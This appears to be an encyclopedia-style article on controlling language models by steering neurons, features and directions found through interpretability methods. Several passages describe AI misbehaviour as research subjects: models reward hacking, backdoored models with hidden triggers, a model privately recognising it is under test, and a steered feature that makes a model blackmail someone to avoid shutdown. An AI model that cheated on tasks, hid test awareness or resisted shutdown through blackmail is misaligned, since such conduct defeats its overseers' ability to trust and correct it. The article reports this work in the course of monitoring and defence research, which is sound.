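# Controlling neural networks through explanations of their internal mechanisms

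## What it means to control a model through an explanation of its parts

In mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, researchers explain what a trained neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. One reason they want such explanations is to control models. If they knew which part of a chatbot produces flattery, they could turn that part down and leave everything else alone. Since 2018, researchers have made roughly this kind of change in image generators and language models, sometimes with striking results. These interventions have also caused unwanted changes, and it is still unclear how much explaining a model's parts helps people control it.

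### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text. Each vector is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in several early experiments). The model's layers then add to the vector at each token position, and these running vectors are called the residual stream.

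GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, stacked one after another, and each contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, write the update that layer $l$ makes to the residual stream $x^l$ in two steps:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l)$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

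(Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, which the formulas leave out.)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, one pair of weight matrices determines how much each token matters to the current one, and another pair determines what information the head copies from those tokens. In "Marie lost her keys because she was tired", a head might carry information from the position of "Marie" to the position of "she".

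The feed-forward block processes each position separately and consists of neurons, usually thousands per layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, using weights that determine which patterns activate it, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. It then multiplies a second set of weights, a fixed output vector, by the result and adds the scaled vector to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

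A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, and they last only for that run. Editing the weights therefore changes every later run of the model, while changing activations affects only the runs in which a researcher intervenes.

A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can single out and change, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers have matched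 to a describable concept.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Anyone with a model's weights already has a complete and exact description of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist having perfect knowledge of every particle, and point out that it is not obvious how to use such low-level knowledge to predict or control what the whole system does. The same list of matrix multiplications describes the model's translations, jokes and arithmetic errors, without identifying what is specific to any of them.

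A mechanistic explanation has to be more selective. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes the idea from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. Such an explanation identifies the parts behind a phenomenon, what each part does, how the parts interact, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. For a neural network, someone first has to decide what the parts are, whereas the parts of a mechanical clock can be seen by opening the case.

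Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, divides the work of explaining a system through its parts into stages. Decomposition splits the system's behaviour into sub-tasks and its structure into parts. Localisation assigns the sub-tasks to the parts. Sometimes researchers can then recombine the parts into a working model. In one of Rabiza's cases, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. They set out to recover the algorithm those neurons had learned and rebuild it from scratch in a new network. Few explanations of language models attempt this much. Most of those that people use for control only localise a behaviour, for example by linking refusal of requests to a direction in the model's activations or to a handful of neurons.

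Explaining a model's mechanism can help us control it because the explanation describes which parts act on which others, and so indicates where to intervene and what should happen next. A reliable rule may only help us predict. For example, a falling barometer precedes a storm, so someone who sees it fall can prepare, but the rule offers no way to stop the storm. Millière and Buckner draw this contrast when they write that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for manipulation that descriptions and general laws do not.

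Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. This definition usefully rules out explanations that sound good and help nobody. But it also makes the question of whether understanding leads to control awkward to ask, because an account that led to neither control nor prediction would not count as understanding. The question is easier to test if understanding is defined separately from control.

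### Causes and interventions

Interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed at length, links mechanism to control. It holds that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger does not bring rain, so the needle is not a cause of rain, however closely the two are correlated. The relation is also one-way, since changing Y does not change X.

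Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of control because a researcher with access to a model can set any activation to any value, hold anything else fixed as needed, and repeat the run exactly. A meteorologist, by contrast, cannot set the air pressure over France and rerun the afternoon's weather.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how much each type of evidence supports. If certain activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer; something earlier in the network could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that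 the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. It is harder still to establish whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Each of these claims needs stronger evidence than the one before, and Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often report the weaker evidence in the language of the stronger claim.

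### Three tests of control

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to cause reliable and targeted changes in a model's behaviour from outside, without necessarily understanding the underlying computation. This definition can be split into three measurable parts.

1. The behaviour moves in the intended direction. This is the on-target effect.
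2. It moves by an amount that the researcher could have predicted from the strength of the intervention.
3. Little else moves. Any other change is a side effect, and an intervention with few side effects has high specificity.

A causal claim in Woodward's sense covers only part of this list. It holds if *some* intervention on X would change Y, regardless of the size of the change or what else depends on X.

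A toy example makes the gap plain. A part of a network has activation $h$, and two outputs depend on it:

$$y_1 = 2h \qquad y_2 = 5 - h$$

At $h = 1$, $y_1$ is 2 and $y_2$ is 4. A researcher who cares about $y_1$ raises $h$ to 2, and $y_1$ rises to 4. The claim "$h$ drives $y_1$" is true, and the experiment confirms it. But the same change lowers $y_2$ from 4 to 3, which the researcher could not have predicted from the claim.

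Now take another network in which $y_1 = 2h$ as before but $y_2$ is always 4. In this network the same intervention has no side effect. An experimenter who records only $y_1$ gets identical readings from both networks at every value of $h$, and has to measure $y_2$ to tell them apart. Knowing that $h$ drives $y_1$ is also not enough to predict the size of the effect. The experimenter has to measure the factor of 2 as well, and in a real network the factor is seldom constant.

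In a language model, $y_2$ stands for many things, such as fluency, arithmetic, honesty on some unrelated subject, and willingness to help with a dangerous request. Nobody can list them all in advance. A fuller explanation could also help here, because a description of everything that $h$ feeds would have let us predict the drop in $y_2$ before anyone changed the network.

For safety work, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) goes beyond the three tests and requires an intervention to be robust, specific and mechanistically understood. Otherwise, the intervention may suppress the visible symptom without changing the computation behind it. The requirement for understanding is the contentious one, because an engineer might reasonably accept an intervention that passes all three tests on every input tried, even though it could fail on others.

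### From image generators to the Golden Gate Bridge

The idea of controlling a network through its parts was first developed on models that generate images. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. Their GANs produced images of scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. They first looked for units (single channels within a layer) whose activity coincided with a particular kind of object in the image. One unit in a dining-room generator was active wherever there was a table, whatever the table's colour, material or angle.

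A unit can track tables without producing any. So Bau and colleagues forced units off, by setting their activations to zero, and on, by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object, and compared how much of the object appeared. With $s_c$ marking where object $c$ is present, they defined the average causal effect of a set of units as

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(\text{image with units on})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(\text{image with units off})]$$

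averaged over many images and locations. Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so they searched for whole sets with a large joint effect.

Some of what Bau and colleagues found looks like control. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, the curtains or the windows from conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is hard to remove when the training pictures show no rooms of that kind without it.

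Forcing on 20 door units in a GAN's pictures of churches added doors that matched the building in size, material and orientation. Setting the same units to the same values in the sky or on a tree added no door. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) traced the same change through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect on buildings than near trees or sky. Something in those layers was therefore cancelling it, but the paper could not explain what. The claim that these units cause doors was true and backed by intervention, but it left out where doors were possible.

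The same study also reports a repair that worked better than these. In about ten minutes of looking at sample images, a person could identify 20 units associated with visible glitches. Switching them off improved a standard measure of realism, on which lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. The repair required finding the right units, but it worked without anyone knowing how they produced the glitches.

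Language models followed in 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took a pair of short prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", ran the model on each, and recorded the residual stream at one chosen layer. Subtracting one record from the other gave a steering vector. They then gave the model an unrelated prompt and, at the same layer, added the vector to the residual stream $h$ with a strength $c$:

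$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

After the vector was added, the rest of the run continued as usual. Some earlier methods of steering language models with vectors needed an optimisation to find each new vector, but this one needed only two short runs of the model. With the love vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful" instead of an insult. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it, and the model's predictions on unrelated text were little affected.

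The first two tests seem to be within reach here, since anyone can adjust $c$. Better measurements, however, showed worse side effects. In a 2024 version of the paper first released as *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner and colleagues reported the best results then available on making text less toxic. They withdrew that claim in the version for the 2025 ICLR conference. On a standard set of prompts, steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best rival method reached 0.090. On text from the message board /pol/, it lowered toxicity by only 6%, from 0.323 to 0.305. Disfluency, measured by how improbable the output was under another language model, rose from 19.3 to 48.0, a large side effect that the toxicity score alone would have missed.

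Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the idea famous with a demonstration in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The largest had about 34 million features, one of which responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest recorded value while the model ran, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

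For 24 hours the public could talk to this altered model. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross. In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison reports that he asked the model for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

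Anthropic called the intervention precise and surgical, which fairly describes the change to the model, since it set one feature out of millions to one value. The effect on the model's output was much less precise. The model talked about the bridge, as intended, but did so in reply to nearly everything. This was useful for a demonstration, where an obvious effect works better than a subtle one. As control, however, the intervention passes the test of direction but clearly fails the test of side effects.

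The experiments with other features are better evidence that the labels were meaningful. Templeton and colleagues named the features from texts in which they were active, then intervened on texts in which they were not, so the results could have shown a label to be wrong. One feature responded to many types of error in computer code. When they set it to three times its maximum on a prompt with correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a prompt with faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault. Someone who understood the label could have predicted both results. It would have been harder to predict that, with the same negative setting and an extra line marker at the end of the prompt, the model would go on to rewrite the code correctly. Templeton and colleagues found that this last effect was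 sensitive to the details of the prompt.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* soon questioned the labels, objecting that when the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the strong activations. Templeton and colleagues also report that the feature responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. An intervention at ten times the feature's maximum activation is far outside the range in which anyone had checked the name.

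In its public summary of the work, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic took the steering results as a sign that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world. It also conceded that finding the features does not show how the model uses them, and that researchers would still have to find the circuits that connect them. This second conclusion has held up better than the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still describes steering as an important test of whether an explanation captures a real mechanism, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation by itself, because one intervention may act on several features at once or work through a pathway that nobody had considered.

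### The order of work

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, describing the parts and then testing the descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also start with localisation, but go on to steer and improve the model. The two accounts, together with checks that early demonstrations turned out to need, suggest roughly the following procedure. Researchers look for parts that may drive a behaviour, then intervene on them to see which are causes. To change the behaviour, they can edit the weights, which alters the model until someone edits it again, or steer the activations, which requires choosing an operation and a strength. They then measure what else has changed. They also need to ask whether a well-chosen prompt or further training could have achieved the same result without the explanation. Two applications depend on the results. In safety tests,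 researchers steer a model to behave as it would if it did not recognise the test. In training, they use internal directions to influence what the model learns.

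## Finding the parts that may drive a behaviour

Before researchers can turn down part of a model, they have to find a part worth trying. They have five common ways of doing this, and the choice depends mostly on whether they have sorted example texts, an already trained dictionary of features, or only the model itself.

| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Texts with the trait and comparable texts without it | The trait is easy to produce on demand |
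| Probe | The same two sets of texts, labelled | The first aim is to detect the trait |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A dictionary trained on this model's activations | Nobody has sorted examples, or nobody knows yet what to look for |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, and a trained stand-in for parts of the model | The question is why the model gave one particular answer |
| Single neuron | The model's weights, and some text to run through it | There is no dictionary and no budget to train one |

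All of these methods yield guesses. Most start from what is active during a behaviour, and a part can be active every time the behaviour happens without causing it.

### Directions from labelled examples

To compute a difference of means, a researcher runs the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that do not, records the residual stream at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

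Suppose the stream had only two entries, and the average activation was (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 0) without it. The direction is (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). Adding a multiple of (2, 1) to the stream should give more of the trait, and subtracting it should give less. The same vector also works as a rough detector. An activation's score is found by multiplying it entry by entry with the vector and adding the results. The average with the trait scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and the average without it scores 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so a new text that scores 6 more closely resembles the texts with the trait.

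The love-and-hate vector of Turner and colleagues was the simplest case, with one text in each group. Averaging over many texts cancels accidental differences between the groups, such as topic, but not differences that are consistent across the whole set. If every flattering reply is also longer than its plain counterpart, the direction partly represents length.

How well a direction works depends a good deal on the texts used to build it. In 2026 someone prompted GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model that tended to get stuck in loops, better at mathematics. Astra wrote short synthetic pairs of texts, one with repetition and one without, and built a direction from them. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found this substantially more effective than building the direction from the small model's real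 attempts at problems. This may be because real attempts that loop also differ from those that don't in length and difficulty, while a synthetic pair can differ in little besides repetition.

It also matters whether the texts show the behaviour or only talk about it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting a direction for risk-taking in four open models. These used task instructions, the model's own decisions, or descriptions of risk-taking dispositions or broader personality profiles. The directions that changed a model's reported appetite for risk were largely separate from those that changed what it did in a risky task. A direction extracted from questionnaire answers could therefore change the model's answers but leave its behaviour much the same.

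Sometimes nobody can assemble the first group. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the example of a deceptive model whose developers may not know a single input that makes it reveal the deception, so they have nothing to average. If they suspect that a particular round of training caused the problem, and they still have the model from before that round, they can subtract the earlier model's activations from the later model's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this with models finetuned on narrow subjects, using only the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar in format to the finetuning data.

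A probe starts from the same two groups but trains a classifier on them, usually a very simple one:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the trait is present. Training sets $w$ and $b$, and $w$ could also serve as a steering direction. It usually doesn't point the same way as the difference of means, because training selects the direction that separates the groups most reliably.

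The two-entry example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the entries vary independently within each group, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 0.25. For bell-shaped data, the best linear classifier weights each entry by its difference in averages divided by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the second entry, although the first differs more on average. This is sensible for detecting the trait, but a push along (0.5, 4) mostly changes the second entry and leaves the first far from its average in texts with the trait.

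People often want a probe only for detection. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes to detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents them as monitors that can run in real time and at scale. A monitor needs only a signal that correlates with the cheating, including on new tasks.

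Steering with such a signal also assumes that changing it will change the behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had published in a post on catching backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a backdoored model would not know the trigger.

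### Features from a trained dictionary

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes an activation $x$ from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer list $a$ of feature activations, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping only a few entries of $a$ active at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

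Researchers can then find a candidate by searching the features' labels or checking which features are active on the relevant prompts. Training a feature dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once for each model. Google DeepMind has released dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and anyone can use the website Neuronpedia to look up features of several open models and steer the models with them.

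The dictionary may, however, lack the feature a researcher needs. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose, who trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and did not get the same features. A dictionary is therefore one of several ways to divide up the activations, and a concept that has its own feature in one dictionary may not have one in another.

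Larger dictionaries also tend to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. This is a problem for the usual selection method, which scores each feature by how closely its activity correlates with the behaviour and keeps the few with the highest scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this approach with several steering methods and tasks, and the top scorers were consistently not the best features to steer with. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, which suggests that a short list of top scorers leaves out related features that could also be used.

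*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that does not use the fixed list of labels. It trains two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers can use such descriptions to decide what to look for, but they still have to find the component to change.

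### Tracing one answer backwards

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Anthropic's Circuit Tracer, which popularised the method, first replaces parts of the model with trained approximations whose units are easier to interpret. It then runs the prompt and computes how much each unit contributed to each later unit and to the token the model produced. The graph's nodes are features, neurons and tokens, and the weight of each arrow is the contribution of one node to another. A researcher who wants to know why the model answered "Austin" can follow the heaviest arrows back from that word and treat the units along the way as candidate causes.

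However, a large contribution does not make a unit necessary. Suppose three units each add 5 to the model's score for "Austin", for a total of 15, and the next best answer scores 9. Removing any one unit leaves 10, so the model still answers "Austin". A large contribution is not always sufficient either. On a slightly different prompt, the rival answer might score 16, and the model would then choose it even with all three units active.

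In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the neurons with the largest contributions in a prompt's graph, held them at a high value, altered the prompt slightly, and counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. On a task of judging whether sentences are positive or negative, with the small model Gemma-2-2B, holding the top three neurons kept the answer the same 46% of the time, while holding the top ten kept it the same 31% of the time. On a set of factual statements to complete, both figures were about 50%.

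The paper's own method goes through the same neurons in order of contribution, keeps each one that makes the answer more stable, stops when stability reaches 90%, and then discards any redundant ones. It reached about 92% stability on both tasks and needed only 1.5 neurons on average on the sentiment task. The score is less impressive than it looks, because the search continues until stability passes 90%. The method also holds each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation recorded on the altered prompts, so it finds neurons that can force an answer at very high activations, which may not be the neurons that originally produced it. That may be good enough for control, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

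### Pushing neurons one at a time

The fixed output vectors of a model's neurons are ready-made directions, and a model with open weights has hundreds of thousands of them. A researcher can choose neurons by the texts that activate them, the words their output vectors promote, or how their activity differs between conditions. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* used the third method to look for neurons responsible for safe behaviour. It consistently identified about 5% of neurons, then checked them by patching.

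It is also feasible to test every neuron in a model. The *Neuron Persona Library* did this with the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, pushing each one up and then down by adding a multiple of its output vector, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

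An advantage of this kind of search is that it starts from effects instead of activity. But the pushes were very large, starting at 1.25 times the usual size of the whole residual stream. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the same prompts were batched differently, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in three different batchings. Another language model labelled all the replies, and no human has checked its labels. The whole library was also built from one question, so a neuron that makes the model take on the persona of a virus there might do something quite different in another conversation, such as one about tax.

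### Detecting a concept and producing it

A language model has to process what it has read before it can produce a reply, and many of its parts do that processing. A feature that is active whenever a chatbot flatters someone may cause the flattery, or it may represent that the user has just shown off a poem, that compliments are the topic, or that the previous sentence was already flattering. The texts that activate the feature look much the same in all these cases.

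Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this into a measurement. For each feature, they listed 20 tokens that its direction would promote if the model's last step were applied to it directly, a technique known as the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are also on this list. A high score means that the feature responds to the same tokens that its direction promotes.

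The output score needs an intervention. Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", pushed the feature up by a factor of 10, and looked at the listed token that now ranked highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and the output score is $P$ with the push minus $P$ without it. A single run of the model is enough, because without the push $P$ is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

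One study scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

One feature from layer 8 was strongly active on the word "primary" (input score 0.82, output score 0.000005). Pushing it moderately had no visible effect related to its label. When it was pushed very strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0, so its label could not have come from the words that activate it, but its output score was 0.81. At the right strength, it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. When it was pushed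 too far, the model wrote "hair" over and over.

Someone who chose features by what activates them would have picked the first of these and rejected the second. Over the whole sample, dropping features with low output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of that gain is almost automatic, since the output score and the success measure count the same tokens. Selecting features only by whether they were in late layers gave an average of about 0.8, so the output score helps more than layer depth alone.

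AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, provided a fairer test. Its score combines how well the text brings in the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement for sparse autoencoders over the benchmark's published results. But their own rerun without filtering any features also scored higher than the published results, perhaps because the sampled instructions differed or the language model that did the grading was unstable. Compared with that rerun, filtering nearly doubled the benchmark score in layer 20, from 0.293 to 0.546, and raised it by about a fifth in layer 31, from 0.387 to 0.470. Output scores therefore help in choosing features, but less than the threefold figure suggests.

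### Two features for "green"

An output score records which words a feature promotes. Two features can promote the same words too and still do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report such a pair in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. They found it when they asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and told it to answer in one word.

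The two features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the feed-forward blocks compute. Both were in similar middle layers and active on the same token of the question. The texts that activated them most were also similar, mostly computer code about the colour green, and nearly all the tokens they directly promoted were words for green. Judging by these usual descriptions, either feature could have caused the answer.

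When the researchers inhibited the second feature, the model answered "Red". Inhibiting the first left the answer at "Green".

The features that each of them feeds explain the difference. Goel and colleagues ranked these downstream features with a measure called TWERA, which weights the strength of the connection between two features by how they are active together on real text. Without that weighting, the list could fill up with connections that hardly ever matter. The first feature feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as #6dbe5b, which web pages use to specify colours. These features predict the next digits of a code or recognise the syntax around one. The second feeds features for naming colours in many languages, including one that makes the model say "green".

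If the first feature serves colour codes, inhibiting it should affect answers that are colour codes. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally gave 00FF00. With the first feature inhibited, it gave 0000FF, which is blue.

To see whether this works more generally, they collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 features. The features in each group looked alike in their standard descriptions, but only one changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when inhibited. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer, and varied how much information it got about each feature. To control for presentation order, they placed the correct feature in every position twice.

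The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature,

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

which is 0 when the correct feature comes first and 1 when it comes last. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the group.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
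| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions did barely better than chance. This is partly because the researchers chose groups of features with similar descriptions, so such descriptions may still be useful in ordinary cases. Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens. Even with everything available, the result was modest. The average score was 0.355, slightly worse than the 0.333 from always ranking the right feature second in a group of four. There were only 10 groups, so a few different rankings would shift the averages noticeably. Goel and colleagues call the problem far from solved, and the collection's results are meant to be treated like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

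The researchers also compared several features related to "desperation" in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the features fed into features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers increased its activation.

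### Neurons or dictionaries

Researchers had to train a dictionary to find the green features, and they did so because they had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed dictionaries as a solution. If superposition causes such mixtures, individual neurons are the wrong thing to study, and a second network has to recover the directions that the first one uses. Directions are also practical for control, because one direction can combine the activity of many neurons into a single quantity that a researcher can increase or decrease.

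In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, makes the strongest version of this argument. In 2019 Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature in an image classifier appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers at the time interpreted this as the network hiding the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now argues that the feature wasn't hidden, because no later neurons use that combination.

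The essay gives other causes for the apparent mess. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that most of the early work studied, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture in language models to gradual growth. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the end of that process would call the neuron's inputs unrelated.

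In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Three years earlier, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily.

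A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neurons therefore affect the rest of the network mostly when they are strongly active, which is also when their descriptions fit best. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activate the neuron, though random text makes the comparison easy. Simulating the neuron token by token from its description was harder, and undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it.

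These results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the results but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures. testingthewaters expects at least some of the techniques to carry over.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, connect the dispute to the difference between what a neuron detects and what it produces. Much of the older evidence was based on what activates neurons, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about a Gospel (John the evangelist). The neuron's automatically written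 description, which is based on when it is active, does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), gives more direct evidence about control. They chose neurons by the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and the content of their output vectors, then steered open models with those vectors. Steering this way changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, with no dictionary or labelled examples. The neurons were less good at detection, usually picking out harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a trained classifier. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) cites further work in which restricting steering to a subset of neurons improved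 it. It also cites a finding that some circuits first described with sparse autoencoders are about as compact when described in neurons.

A researcher with an open model and no dictionary can therefore reasonably start with neurons, though this doesn't settle which unit is the right one for explaining a model. Changing a neuron with a clear meaning can still have side effects. Suppressing the "John" neuron to change an answer about the Gospels, for example, might also disturb the answer about passwords. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and in such cases a single direction that covers them all is convenient.

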